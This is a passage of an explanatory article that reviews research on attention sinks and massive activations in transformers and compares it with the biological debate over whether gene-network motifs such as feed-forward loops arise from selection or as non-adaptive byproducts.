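The effects may have been mild in some models partly because Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only where they first appeared. In Falcon-2-11B, massive activations grow in several stages spread over the middle layers, so later blocks could rebuild much of what the edit removed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found such stages in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, where removing one stage had only part of the effect of removing them all. Growth in several stages might also explain why Oh and colleagues could disable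 a whole feed-forward block in Gemma-2 models without noticeably hurting performance, although zeroing the massive activations in Gemma-2-2B raises perplexity to 102. A small effect from an edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that massive activations are inert.

### Do sinks keep tokens from mixing too much?

These experiments show that many models rely on the patterns, but not what the patterns contribute. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, by Federico Barbero and colleagues, proposes that sinks limit mixing by reducing how much each token takes in from the others. Over dozens of layers, averaging value vectors tends to make the tokens' vectors more alike, until the model can no longer tell them apart.

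The paper supports this with a bound on how much a small change to the input vector of token $i$ can affect the final vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)} .$$

A path runs from $i$ to $j$ through one token per layer. The factor $\bar a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight for the path's step at layer $\ell$, summed over heads, plus an extra term if the path stays on the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change.

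Suppose each layer has a single head that gives the sink 90% of its attention. Every step between two different ordinary tokens then has a weight of at most 0.1, and a path with three such steps has a weight of at most 0.001. Paths can't avoid this limit by passing through the first token, because it attends only to itself. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing the input would also change them. Removing the sink raises the largest possible effect, but not necessarily the actual effect.

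Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much every token's vector changed in every layer, with and without the BOS token. The change spread much further without the BOS token, and the heads they plotted had smoother attention maps. The final vectors also stayed more spread out with the BOS token than without it, and this gap widened as prompts got longer.

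This is good evidence that the sink limits mixing in the trained model. But some of the effect follows from the arithmetic of deletion and would happen regardless of why the sink formed.

The account's predictions about training have had mixed success. It predicts that longer contexts and larger models need more protection from mixing. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters at several context lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths, although the models had similar losses. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

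The larger training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit the over-mixing explanation less well. Limiting contexts to 256 tokens barely lowered the sink ratio, while scoring the model only on later positions, where a token has the most text to mix with, removed most sinks. If sinks existed mainly to prevent over-mixing, the models scored only on later positions should have had more of them.

The head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token suggests a more local reason. In the example from Barbero and colleagues, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest, so the head makes a large update when it responds to an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. They compare the head to an if-else statement whose default is an approximate no-op. It is an example of the active and dormant heads that Guo and colleagues studied.

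The no-op and over-mixing accounts are compatible, because a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. They differ in why training would favour the sink. In the no-op account, the sink helps a single head that has nothing useful to add for a particular token, whereas in the over-mixing account the benefit appears only over the whole depth of the network. The apostrophe head is better evidence for the no-op account, since its behaviour depends on one token and can be explained without the other layers.

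### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect massive activations with another pattern, called a compression valley. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of a layer's matrix of token vectors divide the vectors' total squared length among perpendicular directions, with shares

$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m\sigma_m^2},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

The entropy $H$ is high when many directions have similar shares and close to zero when one direction dominates. In many models it falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the final layers.

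The team proves that massive activations force such a drop. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

$$p_1\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, $M/R$ is about 1,000, and a single direction must hold at least 99.9% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the limit that this puts on the entropy almost coincides with the measured value.

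However, the bound holds even if the other 999 vectors are as varied as before. A drop in entropy can mean simply that one vector is very long, so it isn't evidence that the model has compressed the text. The team found that $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$ in these layers, so the first token's length accounts for nearly all of the effect.

They also tested the link by removing only what an early feed-forward block in Llama-3-8B adds to the BOS token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of becoming about 100 times as long. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. Massive activations therefore sustain both the sinks and the low entropy in this trained model, although models trained with DynamicTanh can form sinks without them.

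Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues theorize from these results that a model works in three phases. Up to about 20% of the model's depth, attention mixes information broadly. Massive activations then appear, and sinks largely halt the mixing until about 85% of the depth. In the last layers, the vectors' lengths become more equal and attention shifts to nearby tokens. The theory fits the observation that middle layers give the best vectors for tasks such as comparing texts, while text generation benefits from the full depth. That observation doesn't show that massive activations cause the phases, and much of the compression that the theory describes may reflect the length of one vector.

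### No-op and broadcast sinks in vision transformers

A no-op sink and a broadcast sink can produce the same stripe in an attention map. Fesser and colleagues therefore looked for both in trained vision transformers with two other measurements. One compares the length of the sink's value vector with those of other tokens. The other, stable rank, shows how much a head's updates differ in direction from token to token. If $U$ is the matrix of those updates, with one row per token and singular values $\sigma_k$, then

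$$\text{sr}(U)=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A stable rank of 1 means that every token receives a multiple of the same vector, while updates with two equally strong directions have a stable rank of 2. A no-op sink should have a value vector close to zero. A broadcast sink should have a value vector of ordinary length and produce updates with a stable rank near 1.

In the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks fell into two groups that match these descriptions. In the early and middle layers, many had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length and a stable rank of about 1. The sink was the CLS token, an extra token commonly used to represent the whole image, in early layers and an image patch in deeper layers. Some heads in the second-largest model had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did.

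Fesser and colleagues tested what the sinks do by zeroing their value vectors or replacing them with others. In their small broadcast model, both layers give more than 90% of their attention to the token that the model has to copy everywhere. Zeroing this token's value vector raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37 in the first layer and to 3.07 in the second, so the model relies on both. The team then replaced the vector with the corresponding one from another input and measured the error against that input's correct answer. Replacing it in the second layer reduced this error from 1.91 to 0.23, while replacing it in the first reduced it only to 1.87. The second layer therefore carries the content, which was not clear from the attention map or the zeroing test.

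The same kinds of edits separated the sinks in trained vision transformers. The table summarizes how much each edit changed the final patch vectors.

| Edit | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value vector to zero | little change | large change |
| Insert the sink's value vector from another image | little change | much less than with an ordinary value vector |
| Insert an ordinary token's value vector | large change | large change |
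| Remove the attention to the sink | large change | large change |

The value vector of a no-op sink has almost no effect because it is nearly zero, but removing the sink forces the head to spread its attention over tokens that do contribute. For broadcast sinks, the results resemble the contrast between zeroing massive activations and setting them to their mean. The model needs the vector, but one from another image works almost as well. In the heads tested, broadcast sinks thus seem to deliver mostly a constant and little information about the particular image.

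Some vision transformers have registers, which are extra learned tokens without image content. The researchers who introduced registers suggested that these tokens gather information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues found instead that the registers' values don't depend on the image and described them as biases. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers took over nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks on patches and the CLS token. Most of these register sinks had very small value vectors, and a smaller group broadcast a vector of ordinary length. Registers therefore move both kinds of sink rather than remove them.

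Fesser and colleagues measured a less expected effect of output gates by training new vision transformers with about 300 million parameters. Because the models were new, the experiment tests more whether sinks can be replaced than whether trained models rely on them. They counted a head as having a sink if at least 90% of tokens gave half or more of their attention to the same token.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
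|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate and global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate eliminated the no-op sinks but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A gate makes the no-op unnecessary because it can shrink a head's output directly, but it provides no new way to send a shared vector to every token. It may make broadcasting easier, since a gated head can attend to a token with a large value vector and suppress the result wherever it isn't needed.

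The global pathway supports this reading. It combines all the tokens into one vector and adds it to each token without using attention. A training penalty also discourages attention from making the same update to every token. Adding the pathway to the gated model cut broadcast sinks by 86%. On its own, the pathway lowered accuracy, so having few sinks doesn't make a model better.

The rise in broadcast sinks is better established than the disappearance of no-op sinks. When a sink had to receive at least half of every token's attention, the baseline had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. The gated model had the most broadcast sinks under every threshold tested. However, each design was trained only once, and the models with the global pathway also started from a different scaling of their layers. Even 3.80 sinks is only about 1% of the 368 heads counted.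 Language models have far more sinks, and gates reduced the total in those models.

### Image sinks in vision-language models

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) removed the strongest sinks from up to three layers of an image generator as it generated images for 553 prompts, with almost no measurable effect. The score for how well the images matched their prompts changed by about 0.001 or less. According to the paper, this refutes the claim that sinks are necessary for the outcomes it measured, but doesn't cover everything the model can do.

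Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, help explain how a strong sink can be inert. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten of them. These models have an ordinary sink in the text, usually near the beginning, and many also have sinks on a few image tokens. The paper counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times as much attention as the average image token and lay outside the object the question was about.

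The image sinks had keys that pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, once the researchers had subtracted the average image key. To remove them, the team changed only this part of the key:

$$k_j'=k_j-\big(k_j\cdot u-m\big)\,u ,$$

where $u$ is the direction of the text sink's key and $m$ is the median of $k\cdot u$ over the image tokens. The edit leaves the queries and values alone. The reverse also worked. Copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens gave them between 91% and 97% of the attention on the image.

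Removing the image sinks changed accuracy by at most three percentage points in four models where every layer can attend to the whole prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 73% of questions correctly both before and after the removal, and 99% of its answers stayed the same. Before the removal, the image sinks in these models received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were short and pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's.

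When the edit removed the image sinks, their attention went mainly to the text sink, so the heads still had a way to add almost nothing. The experiment shows that the image sinks are redundant when the text sink is present, but it doesn't show that the models could do without the text sink.

Gemma-4 differs because most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and a large image pushes the text sink out of that window. In those layers, a few image tokens take 63% to 81% of the attention on the image. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images to fit the whole prompt in the window, 37% to 49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image. So the image sinks partly substitute for text that the layers can't attend to.

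Their value vectors, however, are of ordinary length. In the layer with the strongest image sinks, their contribution is at least as long as the whole attention output, because other contributions partly cancel it. Removing it changes the output's direction substantially. The cosine similarity between the outputs with and without it is between 0.02 and 0.67, compared with at least 0.98 in the four other models. By the criteria of Fesser and colleagues, these sinks are closer to broadcasts than to no-ops.

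The key edit also changed Gemma-4's predictions, with a KL divergence of up to 0.53, compared with at most 0.004 in the other four models. But the edit hardly weakened Gemma-4's image sinks, so this result can't show what happens without them. On a second set of images, the same models' predictions changed much less. The measurements of the value vectors are better evidence that Gemma-4 uses its image sinks.

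An edit can cause harm by itself, as it did in the small model Qwen3-VL-2B. Accuracy dropped from 68% to 61%, although the model had only weak image sinks. The edit had accidentally created a new concentration of attention in the second layer, at almost 1,000 times an equal share. With the first quarter of the layers left unedited, accuracy was 65%, about the same as the 66% from a second run of the unedited model.

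### How training determines what a model relies on

In these experiments, most of the patterns that models can lose without harm either have a backup, like the duplicate image sinks, or contribute almost nothing, like the value vectors of no-op sinks. Llama-2 relies heavily on its first-token sink, many language models rely on their massive activations, and DINOv2 relies on both kinds of sink. But models that show the same behaviour can rely on it to very different degrees.

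Barbero and colleagues trained two models of about 120 million parameters that differed in whether every training text began with a BOS token. They then tested each model with and without the token.

| Training | Test | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed BOS token | with the token | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| No fixed BOS token | without it | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Fixed BOS token | with the token | 90.8% | 2.69 |
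| Fixed BOS token | without it | 0.05% | 7.56 |

Both models predict text equally well when the BOS token is present. Removing it makes no difference to one but raises the other's perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The BOS token is therefore not indispensable, although an intervention on the second model alone would suggest that it is. The first model still has sinks, so this comparison tests whether a model needs the BOS token as its sink, not whether it needs a sink at all.

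Xiao and colleagues found a similar contrast in three models of 160 million parameters. All three had a perplexity of about 18 with the first four tokens in the cache. Without those tokens, perplexity rose to only 28 in the ordinary model, but to 1,235 in a model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text and to 29,214 in a model that used Miller's softmax. The last result is puzzling because Kaul and colleagues found that the same softmax almost eliminated first-token sinks. The three models performed equally well when intact, so the size of the increase doesn't measure how much a pattern improves a model.

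If a large constant is present throughout training, the remaining weights adapt to it. Removing it can then break the model, whether the constant first arose as a useful solution or as a side effect of optimization. The model can also come to rely on a pattern after it has formed, and a test on the finished model can't detect that the reliance developed later.

Barbero and colleagues show an effect that the sink has in a trained model, Gemma 7B, but their experiments don't establish why sinks form. They argue that sinks must provide an important mechanism because they are widespread and come from gradient descent rather than deliberate design. However, a side effect of a widely shared model design would be just as common.

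## Network motifs in gene regulation and their non-adaptive explanations

Some researchers infer that attention sinks are useful because they are common. Biologists have argued since the early 2000s over the same inference about network motifs, the small wiring patterns that are unusually common in gene networks. Many biologists took the motifs' frequency as a sign that natural selection had favoured them for what they do. Others showed that gene duplication and similar processes can make patterns unusually common without such selection.

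### Transcription networks and the feed-forward loop

To make a protein, a cell first copies the protein's gene into RNA, a step called transcription. Proteins called transcription factors control this step for other genes by binding to short stretches of DNA beside them. Activators increase transcription and repressors reduce it. A transcription network is a map of these relations. Each node is a gene, and an arrow runs from the gene for a transcription factor to every gene the factor controls.

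In a feed-forward loop, gene A regulates gene C both directly and through gene B. Each of the three interactions can be activating or repressing, so there are eight types of loop. In the most studied type, all three are activating, and the loop's behavior depends on how C combines its inputs from A and B.

Suppose C needs both A's protein and B's protein (an AND gate), and B's protein takes ten minutes to build up. A signal that activates A for five minutes ends before there is enough of B's protein, so C stays off. A one-hour signal turns C on after ten minutes. When the signal stops, A's protein becomes inactive and C turns off at once. The loop doesn't respond to short signals, which may be noise, but still responds quickly when a long one ends. If either protein alone were enough to activate C, the loop would no longer filter out short signals.

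### Counting patterns against randomized networks

Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, introduced network motifs as a way to break gene networks into simple parts. They found that repeated copies of three patterns make up much of the bacterium's known network. Later that year, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, applied the method to yeast, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, food webs, electronic circuits and web pages.

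The method compares the number of copies of each small pattern with the number in about 1,000 randomized networks. To randomize a network, a program picks two arrows, such as U→V and X→Y, and swaps their ends to get U→Y and X→V. It repeats this thousands of times. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows, so a few very well-connected genes can't produce an excess by themselves. For four-node patterns, the team also preserved the counts of all three-node patterns. A pattern is a motif if fewer than 1% of the randomized networks have at least as many copies as the real one. The usual measure of the excess is

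$$Z=\frac{N_{\text{real}}-\bar N_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}},$$

where $\bar N_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation across the randomized networks.

The table gives counts for the feed-forward loop and for the bi-fan, in which two regulators both control the same two targets.

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Feed-forward loops | Same, randomized | Bi-fans | Same, randomized |
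|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 203 | 47 ± 12 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 127 | 55 ± 13 |

Of the 13 possible three-node patterns, only the feed-forward loop qualified as a motif in the two gene networks. The bi-fan was the only one of 199 four-node patterns to qualify in both.

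Several observations suggested that selection had produced the motifs. Bacteria and yeast are only distantly related, yet they share the same motifs, which occur in unrelated groups of genes with different tasks. Both motifs also appear in the worm's nervous system and in some electronic circuits, which process information too, while food webs have other motifs. The feed-forward loop also had a plausible function. Theoretical models and experiments on gene circuits in living cells have since shown that it can filter out short signals, according to *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology* (Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues, 2019).

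Milo and colleagues were fairly careful in their claims about function, writing that motifs "may" be elementary computational circuits and might also reflect constraints on how a network evolved. But they sometimes inferred selection directly from motif counts. For example, feed-forward loops were rarer than expected in food webs, and they took this to suggest that selection acts against predators that eat both another species and that species' prey.

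### What the randomized networks leave out

The randomized networks serve as a null model of what one would see without selection for the motif. But if the motif is more common in the real network than in the randomized ones, that shows only that the real network isn't a random rewiring. Any process whose effects the rewiring erases could have produced the excess.

Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, demonstrated this with a toy network of 900 nodes on a square grid. They linked nodes at random, but made links more likely between nearby nodes, as they are between nearby neurons in a worm. No rule favoured any pattern, yet three motifs of the worm's nervous system, including the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan, were significantly more common than in 2,000 randomized versions of the network.

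This effect can be large. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 nodes in 100 clusters of ten, and each node sends three arrows to random other members of its cluster. Each node X then has six ordered pairs of targets (Y, Z), and Y sends an arrow to Z with probability 3/9. That makes about 2,000 cases in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z. After randomization, Y's three arrows can go almost anywhere in the network, so fewer than 20 such cases remain.

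The way a network grows can have a similar effect. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also built networks in which new nodes were more likely to connect to nodes that already had many links. Feed-forward loops were significantly over-represented when links ran from older nodes to newer ones, but significantly under-represented when links pointed in random directions. Neither network had undergone selection, although these results would usually be read as evidence that selection favoured the loop in the first and opposed it in the second.

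Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science*, in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005), in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, later noted that the motifs in artificial networks don't entirely match those in real ones. The direction of the arrows shows why a mismatch is likely. If clustering creates a triangle and each side points either way at random, six of the eight possible results are feed-forward loops and the other two are feedback loops, in which A regulates B, B regulates C and C regulates A. Clustering should therefore make feedback loops unusually common too, but Milo and colleagues did not find them among the motifs of the worm or of either gene network.

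The spatial objection is also weaker for genes than for neurons because a transcription factor can travel to distant genes. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves wrote that a spatial null model would be unsuitable for transcription networks. Their examples undermine the general method more than they explain the counts in *E. coli*. A stricter null model might improve the method. *Coarse-Graining and Self-Dissimilarity of Complex Networks* (2004) used one that also preserved how densely each node's neighbours connect to one another, which changed the list of motifs somewhat in an electronic circuit and a protein signalling network.

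### How gene duplication makes motifs

For transcription networks, duplication is a more likely source of motifs than spatial clustering. Suppose that gene X regulates gene Z, and that an error in copying the genome duplicates both. The copies X′ and Z′ are at first identical to the originals. X′ therefore encodes a protein that binds the same DNA sequence as X's protein does, and Z′ has that sequence beside it. One arrow has become four:

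$$X\to Z,\qquad X\to Z',\qquad X'\to Z,\qquad X'\to Z' .$$

This is a bi-fan, and it has arisen without selection for that pattern.

Mottes, Villa and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* that duplication can also create feed-forward loops if X regulates itself. After duplication, X and X′ regulate themselves and each other. If a mutation then stops X′ from regulating X, X still regulates X′ and both regulate Z, which makes a feed-forward loop. X and X′ form a second loop with Z′.

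When a whole genome doubles, a regulator with ten targets becomes two regulators that share 20 targets. Each pair of targets forms a bi-fan with the two regulators, which gives 20 × 19/2 = 190 bi-fans. Most will not last. If each arrow independently had a 50% chance of surviving, only one bi-fan in 16 would keep all four. Selection can influence which arrows survive, so it may still have preserved bi-fans that duplication created.

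Yeast is a good test case because one of its ancestors doubled its entire genome about 100 million years ago. Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, found that 68% of the bi-fans in their yeast network belonged to bi-fan arrays, which are pairs of regulators with many targets in common. The 442 arrays contained about 125,000 bi-fans, compared with about 7,300 expected by chance. Nine of the 17 pairs of transcription factors that remain from the genome duplication still formed arrays. Ward and Thornton attribute almost a fifth of the bi-fans in the arrays to the duplication.

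Duplication is far from the whole explanation, though, because 49% of the bi-fans were in arrays whose two regulators have structurally unrelated DNA-binding parts. Ward and Thornton suggest that these regulators acquired shared targets one by one, as mutations created new binding sites and selection kept some of them. Targets copied in the genome duplication had mostly lost their shared regulation, so traces of duplication survived much better among the regulators than among the targets.

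Arrays also help explain the feed-forward loops. If two regulators share 50 targets and one of them begins to regulate the other, that one new arrow completes 50 feed-forward loops. In 43 of the arrays, at least one regulator controlled another, and these arrays held 1,773 feed-forward loops, 61% of the network's total. Chance would give 36. Because one arrow can complete many loops, the 1,773 loops represent far fewer than 1,773 separate cases of evolution arriving at the same design. When Ward and Thornton kept the arrays fixed and shuffled only the arrows between transcription factors, feed-forward loops were still more common than expected, so the arrays account for only part of the excess.

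The duplication example starts from a single arrow and needs no ancestral motif, so duplication can produce motifs that arise independently of one another. Earlier work found that the copies of a motif are unlikely to descend from one ancestral motif. Some biologists took this as evidence that evolution had independently found a good design many times, but the finding is also consistent with duplication.

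Mottes and colleagues studied a human regulatory network of 122 transcription factors and nearly 10,000 targets. The vertebrate lineage went through two genome duplications about 500 million years ago, and combinations of feed-forward loops and bi-fans that derive from those duplications are still over-represented in the network. The researchers suggest that the duplications made the network more redundant and better at combining signals. Those would be benefits of the motifs, but they don't explain how the motifs first arose.

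### Neutral evolution and comparisons between species

Other biologists proposed that ordinary genome evolution could be enough to produce motifs. In 2006 Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg argued from simulations that feed-forward loops can be a side effect of gene duplications and deletions and of gains and losses of binding sites. In 2007 Michael Lynch argued more generally that mutation and genetic drift, the chance spread of mutations through a population, can shape gene networks without selection for their structure.

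Wang and Zhang (2007), in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, made a similar case about modules, groups of proteins that interact heavily with one another. The modules in yeast barely matched known functions and resembled those of the fruit fly no more than chance would predict. In a simulation, gene duplication alone made a network more modular than its randomized versions. Modules are much larger than motifs, but the study shows that modularity, too, can exceed what a null model predicts without being selected for.

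If selection maintains motifs, the genes in them should tend to be kept or lost together as species diverge. Mazurie and colleagues tested this by comparing baker's yeast with four other yeasts. In a network of gene regulation and protein interactions, they compared 481 copies of three-gene motifs with all 9,962 connected three-gene patterns. This tendency did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.35), although both differed clearly from genes picked at random.

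The result weakens the claim that selection specially protects motifs, but the test is indirect because it records which genes a species has, not which genes regulate which. Two species could share all three genes of a feed-forward loop while only one has the regulatory links between them, and the test would miss the difference. It would also miss cases where selection preserves the loop's function through different genes.

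In a more detailed analysis, *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, Camas and Poyatos (2008) found that the same motif can have several causes within one network. They sorted the 232 feed-forward loops then known in *E. coli* by how many genes the middle regulator, B, controls. When B and the top regulator, A, both have many targets, their targets often overlap by chance, and most of those loops were no more common than in a neutral model.

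Loops in which B has few targets needed more explanation. Some arise because B's gene lies next to the gene it regulates, so one binding site for A between them can affect both. Shared ancestry between genes could account for 15 of the 40 loops in which the two genes are not neighbours. In 20 of the other 25, A was CRP, a regulator that becomes active when glucose is absent, and the target genes had closely related tasks. For example, CRP and the regulator that senses the sugar arabinose jointly control two different arabinose transporters. Camas and Poyatos consider this group adaptive, but its advantage seems to come from coordinating the use of sugars rather than from filtering out short signals.

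### The same wiring can behave differently

Even a motif that selection has favoured need not have a single function. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) modelled the bi-fan with about 30 differential equations that follow the binding of transcription factors and the production of RNA and protein, and tried five variants based on bi-fans in yeast. With all four arrows activating, one target responded only to both regulators together in one variant and to either of them in another. These two variants had the same wiring and differed only in how the target combined its inputs. Ingram et al. concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

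*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015) reached a broader version of this conclusion by examining nearly 17 million three-gene circuits in a model where every gene is either on or off. It defined a function as a distinct pattern of gene activity that a circuit settles into. Each of the 104 possible ways to wire the three genes can perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them can perform more than a hundred. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, objected that this definition of function is too narrow. They showed that wiring does determine more general properties, such as the complexity of a circuit's dynamics and the lengths of the repeating cycles it can produce.

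Real pathways contain feed-forward loops that probably can't filter out short signals. Mazurie and colleagues describe eight loops built from PDR1 and PDR3, two genes that help yeast resist toxic substances. To filter, PDR1 would have to regulate PDR3 strongly, and their targets would have to need both. But the regulation is weak, there is no evidence that the two act jointly on their targets, and they need not be active at the same time.

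Such cases show that we can't tell what a motif does from how often it occurs. They are weaker evidence that selection played no part, because selection acts on particular circuits with particular binding strengths. A count that ignores those details can't distinguish a working filter from a triangle that arose by chance.

### Spandrels and exaptations

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the architectural term "spandrel" for biological features that arise as byproducts. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between the arches that support a dome. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the building had been designed around them. Gould and Lewontin warned biologists against similarly mistaking a feature's present use for the reason it exists. In 2006 Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde suggested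 that network motifs might be spandrels in this sense.

A spandrel can still be useful, in which case it is an exaptation, a feature that serves a function selection did not originally build it for. The bi-fan from the duplication example would be an exaptation if it first arose by accident and a cell later benefited from having two regulators for the same targets. Selection might then preserve and refine it.

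The yeast genes FKH1 and FKH2 show how this could happen. They come from the genome duplication, and their proteins still prefer the same DNA sequence. But the proteins act on partly different genes, because FKH2's also binds DNA together with a third protein, MCM1, while FKH1's does not. Ward and Thornton propose that an existing partnership of this kind, which appears in the network as a bi-fan array, lets duplicated regulators take on different tasks when one copy loses the partner, even though their binding preferences can hardly change.

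In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small simulated networks to recognize patterns and, in some runs, also selected for low connection costs. Those networks became more than twice as modular as networks selected for performance alone, although nothing rewarded modularity itself. When the task changed, the networks selected for low connection costs typically adapted in three generations and the others in 65. The team notes that this modularity might be called a spandrel, but it clearly helped the networks adapt.

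### Evolving a filter on purpose

The duplication and neutral models show that selection isn't necessary for motifs. To test whether selection for filtering would produce feed-forward loops, Xiong and colleagues simulated the evolution of gene networks, mostly with rates measured in yeast. Mutations could change binding sites, alter how fast a cell makes or destroys a protein, and duplicate or delete genes. Gene activity was noisy, as it is in real cells.

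In the main experiment, networks gained fitness by switching on a target gene in response to a lasting signal and lost fitness by doing so for a ten-minute one. The networks that reached high fitness typically evolved feed-forward loops with an AND gate. These loops evolved much less often in three controls, one with no selection, one with no short signals, and one in which short signals did no harm. Neither mutation alone nor selection for simply responding to a signal can therefore explain the loops in this model.

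They also checked that the evolved loops worked as filters. In 25 successful networks, they added a binding site that let one of the two regulators activate the target without the other. Fitness rose slightly when the signal was constant but fell by more when signals were short. The filtering hypothesis predicts this trade-off, since a filter slows the response to a real signal.

Feed-forward loops without an AND gate appeared in the controls as well, mostly because of weak binding sites. A transcription factor in the model recognizes a sequence of eight DNA letters and binds weakly if two of them are wrong. The probability that a random sequence qualifies is

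$$\binom{8}{2}\times0.25^6\times0.75^2\approx0.0038 .$$

A regulatory region in the model has 137 possible binding positions, each in two orientations, so each factor has about one weak site there by chance. Most of the non-AND loops disappeared when the team ignored weak sites, while the AND-gated loops in successful networks remained. A map of real regulatory links that doesn't record binding strength or logic would not distinguish the two kinds of loop.

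The simulation also showed that selection for a function doesn't guarantee a particular wiring. When the signal could not act on the target directly, many networks evolved an alternative to the feed-forward loop, a "diamond" in which the signal activates two regulators that both control the target. One regulator responds quickly and the other slowly, and this difference in speed, rather than a difference in path length, lets the diamond filter out short signals. When the only disturbance was the cell's internal noise, diamonds evolved but feed-forward loops did not.

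These results support the adaptive hypothesis, but they show what selection can do under conditions chosen to make filtering valuable. Xiong and colleagues describe their first set-up as the easiest case they could devise, and they warn that a circuit's present behaviour doesn't prove that past selection favoured that behaviour. The simulation also can't show how often real bacteria or yeasts have faced this kind of selection.

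The signs of the arrows (activation or repression) provide some independent evidence. Only two of the eight types of feed-forward loop are over-represented in *E. coli* and yeast, even after allowing for the overall numbers of activators and repressors. In one, called C1, all three arrows are activating, and in the other, I1, A activates both B and C while B represses C. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* (2005) argues that feed-forward loops are common partly because they are dynamically stable, but all eight types are equally stable. An explanation based only on wiring, whether stability or clustering, can't explain why these two types are over-represented.

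Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, explain the preference by how easily each type can change its function. They calculated how likely each type is to produce each of six responses over time. They then used kurtosis, here a measure of how far a few responses dominate, to place each type on a scale from −3.33 (equally likely to produce any response) to 6 (only ever one response). Their predicted share for type $i$ is

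$$\rho_i\propto\frac{1}{|K_i|-K_0},$$

where $K_i$ is the kurtosis and $K_0$, about 1.33, is the midpoint of the scale. The formula predicts 34% for C1 and 26% for I1, the two most common types, and its predictions correlate with the actual shares at 0.91 in *E. coli* and 0.94 in yeast.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because there are only eight types and the result for I1 depends on the absolute value in the formula. I1's kurtosis is −1.72, about 3.1 from the midpoint. If the formula used that distance directly, I1 would be one of the rarer types. A separate simulation gives better support, because C1 and I1 changed function more readily than the other types under repeated mutations.

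It is also unclear how evolvability would make a motif common. Clune and colleagues point out that evolvability provides benefits only in the long term, so selection for it is indirect and may be weak. A motif that can change its function easily might instead spread because mutations often turn it into something useful. Selection would then favour each copy for its function, and the ease of change would explain why evolution so often produces that motif.

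### Where the dispute stands

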